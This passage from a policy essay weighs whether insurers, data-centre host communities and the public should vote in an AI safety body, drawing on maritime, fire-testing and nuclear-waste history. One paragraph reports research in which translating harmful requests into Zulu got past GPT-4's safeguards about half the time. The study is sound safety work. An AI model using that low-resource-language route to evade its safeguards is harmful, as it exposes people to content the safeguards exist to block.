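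The argument for giving insurers a vote because of their data is strongest where they have decades of claims, as they do for house fires. They have only a few years of AI claims, and an insurer that excludes AI from its policies will stop collecting them. According to Brown University's summary of his book, the political scientist Ross Cheit compared private and public safety standards in four pairs of cases. He found some of the private standards surprisingly strict, but thought government was better placed to survey real-world experience. A safety body could also require insurers to share anonymised claims without giving them a vote, since it would need only the records, not the insurers' opinion of each release.

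### Liability held, and the power to set a price

If insurers vote because they stand to lose money, only those that do should have a vote. A governance body could measure each insurer's exposure by adding up its cover in force without an AI exclusion and subtracting the amount passed to reinsurers. In the hospital example, the insurer's exposure would be $2 million and the reinsurer's $8 million. Insurance regulators could check these figures, but no one can check a developer's forecast of lost sales.

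Giving insurers votes in proportion to their total cover would be risky. An insurer could write a $100 million policy against something that almost never happens, charge very little for it, and gain as many votes as a competitor with a real chance of paying $100 million. Total cover also doesn't show how much an insurer's expected payments differ between the options being voted on. It would work better as a qualification for voting. Insurers with enough cover in force could jointly elect one delegate, whose seat would be suspended if nearly all of them excluded AI.

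The rule would need to exclude captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A developer could put $1 billion into a captive so that it easily qualified, but the captive would vote as the developer wished.

Some people will think insurers don't need a vote because they can already set the price of coverage. An insurer that distrusts a model can charge more, insist on tests or refuse to cover it. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI policy site, urges insurers to do the first two instead of excluding AI. If the law required insurance before a release, insurers could block the release by refusing coverage, and a vote on it would give them a second chance to stop it.

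Without such a law, premiums are a weaker incentive. They have no effect once an insurer has excluded AI altogether, and they often fall on the wrong firm. If the triage tool makes mistakes, the hospital's insurer raises the hospital's premium, but only the software company or the model's developer can fix the fault. The hospital could threaten to change supplier, but switching is difficult. Like deployers, insurers therefore need information from a developer that may have no contract with them.

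The case for giving insurers a vote is strongest on disclosure, incident reporting and the criteria for auditors. CSIS wants governments to license independent verifiers because audits would let insurers price AI coverage using evidence instead of guesswork. California's SB 813 provides for such verifiers but does not name insurers among the groups to consult.

### Eight merchants, eight underwriters, eight shipowners

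Underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, once controlled the Society for the Registry of Shipping, which judged whether British merchant ships were seaworthy. The society later became Lloyd's Register, which is separate from the Lloyd's insurance market. From the 1760s, the society published a book that graded ships, with A1 as the best grade. According to the University of Oxford's *The "A1" Reputation of the Lloyd's Register of Shipping*, almost all of the society's 11 committee members were underwriters, and anyone who showed the book to an outsider had to pay a fine.

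In 1797 the underwriters' society changed its rules so that a ship built in London stayed in the first class for 13 years, while an identical ship from another British port stayed there for eight. Shipowners were furious, and in 1799 they helped found a competing register. The two registers graded many of the same ships, and users came to suspect that politics influenced both. By 1833 the underwriters' register had 163 subscribers and the shipowners' register had 75, and both were nearly out of money.

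The two registers merged in 1834 under a committee of 24, with eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners. Wilcox, Phillipson and colleagues (2025), in *The Lloyd's Register Archive*, describe the three groups as "roughly equal" as the committee later grew. If each group voted as a bloc, passing a rule took two of the three. Underwriters had gone from near-total control to a third of the seats, but the first joint register had 721 subscribers, about three times as many as both books had the year before.

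Insurers voted on the committee and also contributed money. The four big marine insurance companies in London subscribed 100 guineas each, and The Original Record's *Owners of British Merchantmen* adds that Lloyd's insurers gave £1,000 towards a new system of surveyors. Insurers also had influence outside the committee because they charged lower premiums for ships built to the Register's rules.

The committee's constitution barred shipbuilders from membership because they would have threatened its impartiality, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *How Lloyd's Register Technical staff drive maritime safety*. The equivalent in AI would be to give votes to deployers and insurers but not to developers. Without shipbuilders, the committee knew little about construction and was slow to accept new materials. In 1863 it declined to grade a ship with a steel hull. From 1891 a technical committee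 included six shipbuilders and six engineers, elected by professional institutions, but the main committee still made the final decisions on the rules. An AI safety body could similarly include developers on a technical committee without letting them make the final decisions.

Sailors had no seats at the Register either, and their experience is a warning. In the 1870s the Member of Parliament Samuel Plimsoll campaigned against shipowners who sent out overloaded and overinsured ships. He argued that insurance was part of the problem because each underwriter took only a small share of any one ship, so few had enough at stake to investigate a suspicious sinking. An owner could therefore recover the value of a ship whose crew had drowned. Parliament made owners mark a load line on their ships in 1876 but let them choose where to put it until 1890.

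Parliament later gave insurers a smaller share of the seats on the committee that advised on rules for lifeboats and other life-saving equipment. Under Schedule 17 of the Merchant Shipping Act 1894, which Ireland's Law Reform Commission still publishes, shipowners' associations chose five members, Lloyd's, Lloyd's Register and the London underwriters chose two between them, and seamen's societies also had seats. The insurers' smaller share is reasonable because the committee was concerned with saving lives rather than ships and cargo.

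Insurers still vote at Lloyd's Register. Underwriters and the mutual associations that insure shipowners against liability sit on its Classification Committee, the only body that can grant, suspend or withdraw a ship's class, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *History of Lloyd's Register's Classification Committee*. The foundation says no other classification society has outside members on such a committee.

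### The laboratory that insurers paid for

Insurers considered refusing to cover the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, whose Palace of Electricity had miles of untested wiring close to flammable plaster and jute. They brought in an engineer, William Merrill, to inspect it, and then insured the fair. In 1894, Merrill used their money to set up a laboratory for testing electrical products. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), and UL's *Engineering Progress* (2019) tells its early history.

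At first, insurers both funded UL and helped decide which reports it issued. Merrill said in a 1914 speech, reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012), that UL issued only reports that a council of 22 experts had formally approved. UL's history describes many members of its councils as prominent underwriters. They sat as experts and had no stake in the products, so they were closer to independent members than to stakeholder delegates.

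In 1917 Underwriters Laboratories (UL) separated its finances from the insurers' national board (*Underwriters Laboratories, Inc* gives the year as 1916). Manufacturers then paid for the tests whether their products passed or failed, and about half failed. Insurance underwriters stayed on UL's councils, and a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired its board from 1921 to 1938. Insurers therefore kept much of the authority even though manufacturers paid. This was a better arrangement than at the credit-rating agencies before 2008, where no outsider had to approve the ratings.

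The insurers had their own reason to want separation from UL. Before the split, one of their leaders worried that lawsuits over UL's decisions would also involve the national board. An insurer that voted to release an AI model might face the same problem, because victims could sue it over the vote or cite the vote if the insurer refused to pay a claim.

UL's first official test, of asbestos paper, also shows the limits of an insurer's judgement. The paper would not burn, and over the following decades UL and the fire insurers helped make asbestos popular in American homes and schools. Asbestos saved people from fires, which the insurers paid for, but its dust killed many who breathed it in, which cost fire insurers nothing at the time. Liability insurers later paid enormous sums for asbestos claims, which helped bring the Lloyd's market close to ruin in the 1990s. Insurers tend to vote to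 protect people from the losses they cover now, but a new technology may do most of its harm in some other way.

Insurers now have a smaller formal role at UL. UL Solutions' *Councils* lists insurance representatives on its electrical, fire and security councils, which only advise. In 2000 UL announced that panels of manufacturers, consumer groups, regulators and trade associations would vote on its standards. People from the insurance business can still help run UL as individuals. In 2010 UL elected as a trustee the chief executive of Verisk, the company whose staff later wrote the AI exclusions, according to UL's *Verisk Analytics CEO Frank Coyne elected to Underwriters Laboratories' Board of Trustees* (2010).

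### Nuclear operators who insure each other

After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and rate one another's reactors. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) considers those ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection can raise an operator's premiums. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports that NEIL provides essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear utilities.

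Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. Its *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) calls the operator of a Texas plant the "Member Insured". After heavy losses, NEIL can charge each member up to ten times its yearly premium, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited*. A careless operator can therefore cost all the others money, which gives them a reason to take INPO's inspections seriously.

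NEIL has no vote at INPO, whose directors are mostly executives of the companies that own NEIL. Giving it one would add little except a second vote for those companies. If AI developers founded a mutual insurer, a safety body should count the insurer's vote with theirs, as it would a captive insurer's. Sharing the cost of accidents is the more useful part of the model, because a developer that had to help pay for its rivals' accidents would want them to pass their safety tests, whether or not any insurer had a seat.

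NEIL's property policies pay for damage to the plant, while the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with damage to everyone else. The operator of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of liability cover from a pool of insurers. If an accident does more damage than that, the operators of all large reactors contribute to a second layer of cover. The two layers total roughly $16 billion, beyond which the operators owe nothing more and Congress decides what to do. For Three Mile Island, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, including a settlement with residents, according to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Compensation for Japan's 2011 Fukushima accident has passed ¥10 trillion, several times the American limit.

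Insurers in this system pay claims and set conditions, but they don't vote on safety rules or licences. The NRC makes those decisions. It also requires operators to carry at least $1.06 billion of property cover at each site, so that there is money to make a damaged reactor safe and clean it up.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for AI, with the government covering catastrophic, correlated losses that private insurers can't absorb. This might persuade insurers to drop some of their exclusions, because their losses would be capped. It would also make taxpayers the insurers of the worst accidents, without an insurer's power to raise the price or refuse the risk. Taxpayers would then have a stronger claim than private insurers to vote on how much risk developers may take.

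## Host communities

Deployers and insurers lose money mainly when a model goes wrong. People who live near a data centre carry a burden even when the model works perfectly, because the computers need electricity, cooling and land. This burden gives them a good claim to vote on the data centre itself, but no stronger claim than anyone else to vote on the safety of the models trained there.

### The neighbours of Colossus 2

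SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trains its Grok models at a data centre called Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. The grid couldn't supply enough power in time, so the company set up trailer-mounted gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. By July 2026 regulators had counted 69 of them, with enough capacity to power more than 1.4 million homes, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

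The turbines give off nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs and helps form smog. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Lee (2026) used two satellites to measure the gas above the site. Nitrogen dioxide rose by about half as the turbine fleet grew, the most anomalous increase among 656 US urban locations since 2020. About 116,000 people live in the hotspot, most of them Black, and regulators have no nitrogen dioxide monitor there.

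The noise from the plant could be four to 16 times as loud as the usual background in a quiet suburb, according to an acoustics firm's report cited by Scientific American. Taylor Logsdon, who lives nearby, says it keeps her children awake. She doesn't think her family could afford to move.

Southaven is an extreme case. In Ashburn, Virginia, researchers measured 28.0 decibels in a neighbourhood about 60 metres from a data centre and 22.3 in one about three kilometres away. The difference is noticeable, but 28 decibels is about as loud as a whisper. *Data Centers* (2026), which quotes these readings in a discussion of Brazil, warns against generalising from one region to another.

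Even in Memphis the evidence is mixed. University of Memphis researchers studied Colossus 1, an older and smaller site, in The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*. Satellite readings showed no significant change in fine particles after the site opened in September 2024. The researchers' computer model, which relied on company-reported emissions, also estimated nitrogen dioxide levels well below national limits. These results don't contradict Lee, who studied a different site with far more turbines.

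Power prices affect many more people than noise does. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that data centres slightly lowered average American electricity rates between 2015 and 2024, but warns that supply shortages could reverse this. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled 371 data-centre projects announced in Texas. In one representative case, the projects add 1.64 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. If developers can build new gas plants near the data centres, the increase falls to 0.92 cents, but households near those plants would be exposed to more exhaust.

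Water costs can rise too. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites a projected 33% increase in water rates over two years in Newton County, Georgia, which has a large data centre, though rates can rise for other reasons.

In return, a host community gets tax revenue and a few permanent jobs. Southaven's mayor expected more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in extra revenue for the city, the county and the schools. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, an early estimate was 50 to 100 permanent jobs, according to FOX6 News' *Port Washington data center project; city, town approves annexation agreement*. By April 2026 the promise had grown to 1,000, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Wisconsin Town Votes to Restrict Tax Incentives for OpenAI Data Center* (2026).

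### Siting, operation and model safety

The harm a data centre does to its neighbours depends on two kinds of decision. Siting decisions cover whether to build it and where. Operating decisions include how many turbines it may run, how loud it may be at night and where its water comes from. People who will live beside the building for decades have a strong claim to a vote on both.

Host communities need more than a vote on the site, which may not protect them on its own. In January 2026 SpaceXAI said it was running 27 turbines in Southaven. Six months later there were 69, so residents who had voted to accept 27 would have ended up living with more than twice as many.

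Model safety is different because a model can do harm far from the computers that trained it. According to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026), Grok has helped launch missiles in the conflict with Iran. The people those missiles endanger don't live in Southaven. The developer can also move its work to another site. Grok's training has moved from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2, and Anthropic now rents capacity at both. Some people in Memphis have therefore become hosts to a different company's models, though nothing has changed where they live.

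Living near the computers that trained the model gives people almost no stake in the 60-day case. The computers would probably spend the two months on other work, so the neighbours would hear the same turbines whether or not the body delayed the release. They could lose money if the model broke into their bank, but people who live far away face the same risk.

Some safety rules would affect host communities more than other people. For example, a rule that allowed developers to train frontier models only at a few heavily guarded sites would concentrate the noise and exhaust there. Host communities should have votes on a rule like that and on rules for backup generators.

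People sometimes use a decision about a data center site to object to AI itself. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Port Washington Annexes Land for Data Center* (2025) reports that Caleb Tydrick, who lives near the proposed site, urged the council at a public hearing in Port Washington to make sure that the technology was "not resulting in death and destruction". A town can refuse its land for that reason, but the developer can then train the same model in another town. A town that approves the site also cannot accept the model's risks on behalf of everyone else.

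### What local voters decided

Local governments were already pausing data centre projects in 2025. That December, for example, commissioners in DeKalb County, Georgia, extended a moratorium on new data centres, according to CBS News' *DeKalb leaders extend data center moratorium to June*. In 2026 many places let residents vote directly. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on 3 November and favoured limits in 40 of them.

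Many of these measures apply only to data centers above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) therefore overstates the results when it describes nearly all of them as bans or halts to development. It also reports that more than half began as citizens' initiatives, so residents often wrote the measures they voted on.

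Three votes in Wisconsin, all of which Schulz (2026) describes in *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*, show how much their legal force can vary:

| Place and date | Who could vote | Question | Result | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, April 2026 | City voters | Should large tax incentives for development need voters' approval? | About 66% yes | Binding on future projects |
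| Wrightstown, August 2026 | Village voters | Do you support data centres here? | 87% no | Advisory |
| Janesville, November 2026 | City voters | Should projects over $450 million on a former car factory site need voters' approval? | About 63% yes | Binding |

Both binding measures give residents another vote when a large project is proposed, so they can look at the actual plan before they decide. Neither measure bans data centres. Business groups object that these votes make investment less predictable and could also delay housing and factories.

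The industry won only one vote, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people. Construction of a large data centre began there less than a month after residents learned of it, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. About three-quarters of voters rejected a measure to slow such projects. One councilman had feared that the company would respond by taking its site out of the town's boundaries, which would have cost the town tax revenue. If companies can do this, they can choose which residents vote on their projects.

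Elected councils decided most of the moratoria. In August, Durham County, North Carolina, voted 4–1 for a nine-month pause on large new data centres. WHQR's *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026) reports that one commissioner doubted the county could enforce limits on the centres' electricity use. In October, a one-year moratorium failed in the Memphis council on a 6–6 vote. The council then passed a 135-day pause on construction, though some members said they had not had time to review it, according to CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium*.

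Most of these votes came too late to affect the projects that prompted them. Port Washington's measure does not apply to the $15 billion data centre already under construction there. In many states, a developer that already has its approvals can still legally build under the old rules.

Residents may not get a vote if a developer takes them to court. In Imperial County, California, five residents proposed a ballot measure to ban data centres, but withdrew it after a developer organised a lawsuit against it. One of them said that "as working class residents", they couldn't take the financial risk, according to KPBS's *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers* (2026). In Port Washington, by contrast, the city defended the voters' measure, and in October a judge rejected a challenge from business groups, as FOX6 News' *Port Washington data center, judge upholds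 voter approval ordinance* (2026) reports.

Some places negotiate benefits instead. A Memphis ordinance sets aside a quarter of the property tax from SpaceXAI's facilities, up to $100 million, for projects within about five miles of two of its sites. SpaceXAI also promised to build a plant to recycle water for cooling, but it stopped work partway through, and the city had no binding agreement to make it finish.

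### The other Port Washington

The data centre's land was in the Town of Port Washington, a separate municipality next to the City of Port Washington. In May 2025 the city council voted unanimously to annex the first 562 acres, according to TMJ4 News' *Port Washington annexes first 560 acres of town land* (2025). The town's residents don't elect that council and could not vote in the city's referendum the following April.

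Ben Donajkowski, who lived inside the project area, asked the council whether the city would bother to enforce noise limits if most of the people who heard the noise lived outside the city. His worry is sensible, because councillors would lose no votes by ignoring people who can't vote in city elections.

The city had power over its neighbours even without annexation. Didier's *Understanding Extraterritorial Powers*, published on the town's website, explains that Wisconsin law lets the city restrict how people divide and develop some land outside its limits. The town can respond only with a formal objection, which has no legal effect. The people of Holt had the same complaint about Tuscaloosa.

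The town's residents had some indirect influence, because they elect the town board and an older border agreement protected the land from annexation until 2026. In a new agreement, the board gave up that protection in exchange for $150,000 a year from the city for five years, instead of the roughly $20,000 that state law requires, according to Ozaukee Press' *City, town ink land deal for data centers*. The city's mayor told Wisconsin Public Radio that the data centre would almost double the city's tax base and could halve its residents' property taxes. The town board may have made the best bargain it could, but the city got most of the money, and many of the people closest to the site still live outside the city.

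Residents near the Southaven turbines are in a worse position. Mississippi authorised the fleet, but two-thirds of the people in the hotspot that Lee identified live in Tennessee and cannot vote in Mississippi's elections. Even Mississippi residents had little influence. More than 300 people came to a hearing on permanent turbines, and every speaker opposed the permit. No member of the board that would decide on the permit attended, according to local news reports.

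A lawsuit is one remedy that doesn't depend on where people vote. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has sued SpaceXAI under the federal Clean Air Act. In October the judge refused to let the federal government end the case, ruling that Congress meant to let individuals sue when governments won't enforce the law. She also rejected the company's argument that its turbines needed no permit because they were mobile, according to Engadget's *Judge says xAI must face NAACP lawsuit on data center pollution*. But a court can only enforce the limits in the law, so a lawsuit doesn't give neighbours a say in whether they want the plant at all.

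### Consent to nuclear waste

Canada, Sweden and Britain each spent years trying and failing to impose a site for burying nuclear waste, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Each then began looking for a community willing to host the site.

| | Ignace, Canada | Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, Canada | Östhammar, Sweden | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The township council, after a poll of residents | Members of the nation | The elected municipal council | People in the "potential host community" |
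| Threshold | None fixed in advance | Set by the nation | A majority of the council | None fixed in national policy |
| Right to withdraw | Until a final agreement | Until a final agreement, with the nation's own assessment still to come | Until the government grants the permit | Until the public vote or survey |
| Payments | About C$170 million over the project's life | Under the nation's own hosting agreement | A share of up to 2 billion kronor | Up to £1 million a year, rising to £2.5 million once deep drilling starts |

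Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, funded by the waste producers, asked communities for a "compelling demonstration of willingness" and let each decide how to give one. In Ignace, about 640 people took part in a poll in April 2024, and 77% were in favour. The council then voted unanimously to accept the project. In November, members of Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted to let the project go forward to detailed study, but the nation stressed that this was not yet approval.

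The organisation chose their area ten days later. The other candidate, South Bruce in southern Ontario, had also voted yes, but by only 78 votes out of more than 3,000. A bare majority is a weak basis for a project that will last for millennia. A data centre lasts only decades, but a body that wants lasting consent could still require more than a simple majority.

The Canadian boundary depended partly on which communities volunteered, and a community's willingness does not show that it is the right one to ask. The site is about 40 kilometres from Ignace and outside its limits. A few small settlements are closer, but they have no municipal government and had no formal vote. Eagle Lake First Nation, which regards the site as part of its territory, asked the Federal Court in December 2024 to overturn the choice of site.

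Sweden defines host communities by existing municipal boundaries. Its environmental law gives a veto to the council of the municipality where nuclear waste will go, but not to neighbouring municipalities. The government can override the veto in exceptional cases, if no better site exists. Östhammar's council agreed to a repository in 2020 by 38 votes to 7, and the government approved the project in 2022.

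Britain's rules for siting a nuclear waste repository come closest to defining the host community by where the effects would fall. The potential host community consists of the electoral wards that would contain the buildings, the tunnels beneath them and the transport links to the nearest main road, railway or port. Before the developer can apply for permission to build, residents must show their support through a referendum, a consultation or a representative survey. Until then, local councils can withdraw the community from the process, as councils in Lincolnshire did in 2025. No community has yet reached the test of public support.

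A version of the British rule would suit data centres well. The electorate for a siting vote could include every ward where the developer forecasts significant noise or air pollution, whichever municipality it is in. In Port Washington, that would have extended the vote to many of the town's residents. It would have been harder in Southaven, where it would have needed an agreement between two states, but the plume would at least have been mapped before anyone voted.

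The comparison with buried waste doesn't extend to model safety, because a frontier model could harm people anywhere. If the waste leaks, the people living above it are likely to suffer first, so one local vote can reasonably cover both where to put it and how much risk to accept.

### Objections to local consent

A local veto may just move the harm to a poorer place. Something similar may have happened in Memphis. After protests and the threat of a lawsuit, dozens of temporary turbines disappeared from Colossus 1 around the time similar ones began to appear in Mississippi. KeShaun Pearson, a campaigner who grew up near Colossus 1, says companies treat communities like his as "the path of least resistance".

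But companies took that path without any local vetoes, and a vote might have blocked it. Poorer places do use their votes when they have them. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents have long fought pollution from warehouses and trucks, nearly 80% of voters voted to restrict data centres. A better answer to the objection is to combine local votes with minimum national standards for noise and air quality, which would give some protection to towns that vote yes or never get a vote.

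A struggling town may want a data centre. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in 2026, but the governor vetoed it because it made no exception for a project in Jay, a town that had lost its mill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Minneapolis Approves Six Month Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026). Under the moratorium, people far from Jay would have turned down jobs for the town. This is a reason to let the town decide about noise and land, but not about air pollution that drifts into the next county.

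Payments from developers may also pressure towns to consent. "It's hard for any community to just say no and turn it down," a Southaven alderman told Scientific American. If a town can't fund its schools without the money, its consent doesn't show that it finds the noise acceptable. But banning these payments would leave the town with the noise and no compensation.

Compensation doesn't always make people more willing to host a facility. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in a part of Switzerland being considered for a nuclear waste site whether they would accept it. About 51% said yes. When the offer included yearly compensation, only about 25% did, perhaps because people who had seen accepting the site as a civic duty now saw the payment as a bribe.

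Sweden found a way to pay communities without buying their votes. In 2009, while Östhammar and Oskarshamn were both still candidates to host a nuclear waste repository, the nuclear industry agreed to invest in both, with three-quarters of the money going to the one that lost, since the winner would get the jobs. A data centre developer could similarly pay every shortlisted town for its time, and then pay the people who live with the noise rather than the municipality that contains the building.

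The most serious objection is that residents have to rely on the company for information, and they can't weigh drawbacks they haven't been told about. One Southaven alderman signed a nondisclosure agreement a few days before the project became public, so he couldn't discuss it with his constituents. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, officials approved a $165 billion data centre in a closed meeting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Socorro County Officials in New Mexico Agree to Vote* (2026).

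Residents' lack of information is a reason to improve the vote rather than drop it, because the officials who would decide instead may know just as little. Sweden's nuclear industry pays into a national waste fund, which gave municipalities money to hire their own experts and inform residents. Local governments could charge data centre developers for the same purpose and refuse to hold a vote until the forecasts for the project were public. They could also write the forecasts into the permit, so that residents consented only to what they had been told. If Southaven had agreed to 27 turbines on those terms, SpaceXAI would have needed new consent before switching on the 28th.

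## The general public, people abroad and future people

Nobody can map the people a frontier model might affect the way engineers can map a data centre's noise and exhaust. The bank customers in the 60-day case could live in any country, and a catastrophe with lasting effects would also harm people who haven't been born. These people can't all sit on a safety body, so they would have to elect representatives, or someone else would have to choose who votes on their behalf.

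There are five main ways to do this. They differ in who authorises the representative and who can remove one who does the job badly:

| | Who authorises the representative | Who can remove the representative |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ballot | People who register and vote | The same voters, at the next election |
| Government | Citizens, where elections are free | Citizens, by voting out the whole government |
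| Civil society group | Its members, or its founders and funders | Usually the same people |
| Random selection | Whoever sets up the lottery | Usually nobody, but terms are short |
| Guardian | A government or parliament | The same government or parliament |

### A worldwide election

In October 2000, internet users around the world elected five of the 19 directors of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates the internet's addresses. Anyone with an email address and a verifiable postal address could join and vote for free. The Carter Center (2000) reported that 158,000 people registered, about 76,000 activated their membership with a number sent by post, and 34,035 voted. The voters made up 45% of those eligible, but only about one in 10,000 of the world's internet users at the time.

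Thousands more may have tried to register and failed because ICANN's server was overloaded, and some of the letters arrived late or not at all. The Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* judged the election largely open and competitive but found it almost impossible to check the voter list.

Each of five regions chose one director. In Africa 130 people voted, and in Asia-Pacific 17,745 did, so an African vote counted about 136 times as much. The committee that designed the election accepted such differences because a single worldwide count would probably have left Africa and Latin America without a director. It expected later elections for four more seats, in which the whole world could vote together, to restore the balance.

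Those elections never took place. In the 2000 election, Karl Auerbach, a fierce critic of ICANN, won the North American seat with 1,075 votes to his nearest rival's 771, according to ClickZ's *The Election Is Over* (2000). His victory showed that users could put an opponent of the management on the board, and that an organised group would need few votes to win a seat.

In ICANN's *President's Report* (2002), M. Stuart Lynn called elections by unknown, self-selected voters "fatally flawed". He argued that they invited fraud and capture, and had taken up much of a small organisation's time and money. The following month, according to ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes* (2002), the directors voted to move away from global elections by 14 to 1, with Auerbach opposed and two abstentions. The board also refused, by 12 votes to 5, to promise any mechanism for choosing successors to the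 elected directors. It adopted new bylaws that October, according to ICANN's *Evolution and Reform* (2002), and a nominating committee took over much of the work of choosing directors.

The other directors cancelled the next election, at which the voters could have removed a bad director. A safety body with elected members would need to protect its elections in a law or charter that its board could not change alone.

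An ICANN committee proposed a different electorate, the tens of millions of people who held domain names (ICANN, 2001). They would be easier to identify, but critics thought the group too narrow. Similarly, an AI safety body that let only a chatbot's account holders vote could check who they were, but it would exclude bank customers who had never used the model.

### Facebook's 30% rule

Facebook let its users vote on its rules three times between 2009 and 2012. They chose between two versions of the company's policies rather than electing representatives, and the result was binding only if 30% of users voted.

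| Vote | Users | Votes cast | Turnout | What voters preferred | What Facebook adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 200 million | About 640,000 | 0.32% | New rules (about 75%) | New rules |
| June 2012 | Over 900 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | Old rules (87%) | New rules |
| December 2012 | Over 1 billion | 668,872 | 0.07% | Old rules (88%) | New rules |

In the first vote, Facebook waived the turnout threshold and treated the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that the company also promised to lower the threshold. But Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* shows that it still required 30% turnout in June 2012. This time the voters disagreed with the company and lost.

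*Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012) reports that Facebook's December proposal included abolishing user votes. About 300 million users would have had to vote to stop it, more than twice the number of votes in the previous month's US presidential election. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) announced for Facebook that fewer than 1% of users had voted and that the changes would go ahead.

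A turnout threshold like this counts everyone who doesn't vote as a supporter of the company. Many had good reason not to vote, because working out the difference between the two versions in 2009 took an hour, the Los Angeles Times estimated. A safety body's test rules would be even harder to work out. People do vote when a question is clear and directly affects them, as they did on data centres, but few would vote every month on how to test a model. Voting occasionally for a representative would take them much less effort.

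### Votes cast by governments

Lynn proposed giving governments more influence instead, because he thought they had a better claim to represent the public than a few thousand volunteers. The United Nations uses governments in this way for its two new AI bodies, which deal only with non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 expert members. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They serve in a personal capacity, so the two Americans don't represent the United States. The resolution contains no procedure for removing a member early. The panel assesses evidence but may not prescribe policy.

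The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of up to two days. Companies and civil society groups can take part, but nobody votes on binding rules. Two co-chairs appointed by the Assembly's president choose the main topics and write a summary. After the 2027 meeting, its co-chairs are to hold consultations between governments to seek "common understandings" on priorities, and other groups can only contribute views.

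In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate said her government would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member.

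In November, a UN committee voted by a much closer margin, 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Aleshin (2026), in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, a report from a Russian state broadcaster, notes that Russia proposed the draft and quotes a Russian diplomat who presented it as a defence against domination by a few countries and corporations.

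Each state has one vote in the Assembly, so Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people count as much as India's 1.4 billion. A more basic problem is that a government's vote may not reflect what its people want. Russians can't freely vote out their government. Americans can, but someone who votes for a president because of his tax policy may dislike his AI policy. A government may also favor its own country's developers over the people those developers put at risk, at home or abroad.

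### African demands for a part in testing

In a preliminary report in July, the UN panel warned that many developing countries depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect or audit (WAM, *AI moving faster than governments can keep up*, 2026). The panel includes experts from Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda (IISD, *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, 2026), but some Africans want their own institutions to test these systems.

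On 27 October, Eswatini's standards authority and AICE Africa, an organisation that works on AI skills and governance, opened a centre to train regulators and auditors. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reports that they also plan a laboratory to test AI systems under African conditions and want African experience to influence global standards.

A delegate from abroad could contribute language skills that developers may lack. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach at Brown University found that harmful requests in English got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, less than 1% of the time. When they translated the same requests into Zulu, about 53% got through. Newer models may do better, but a body that tests only in English wouldn't know. Zulu is closely related to Swazi, Eswatini's main language, so testers there would have been well placed to find the fault.

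A seat for Eswatini's government would still not give its people much say, because the king appoints the prime minister and political parties can't contest elections. An independent African laboratory with the right to demand a test might protect Swazis better than their government's vote. According to Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, a new African AI council will advise governments on public participation, among other things. But advice does not oblige a government to share its vote.

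### The Paris declaration

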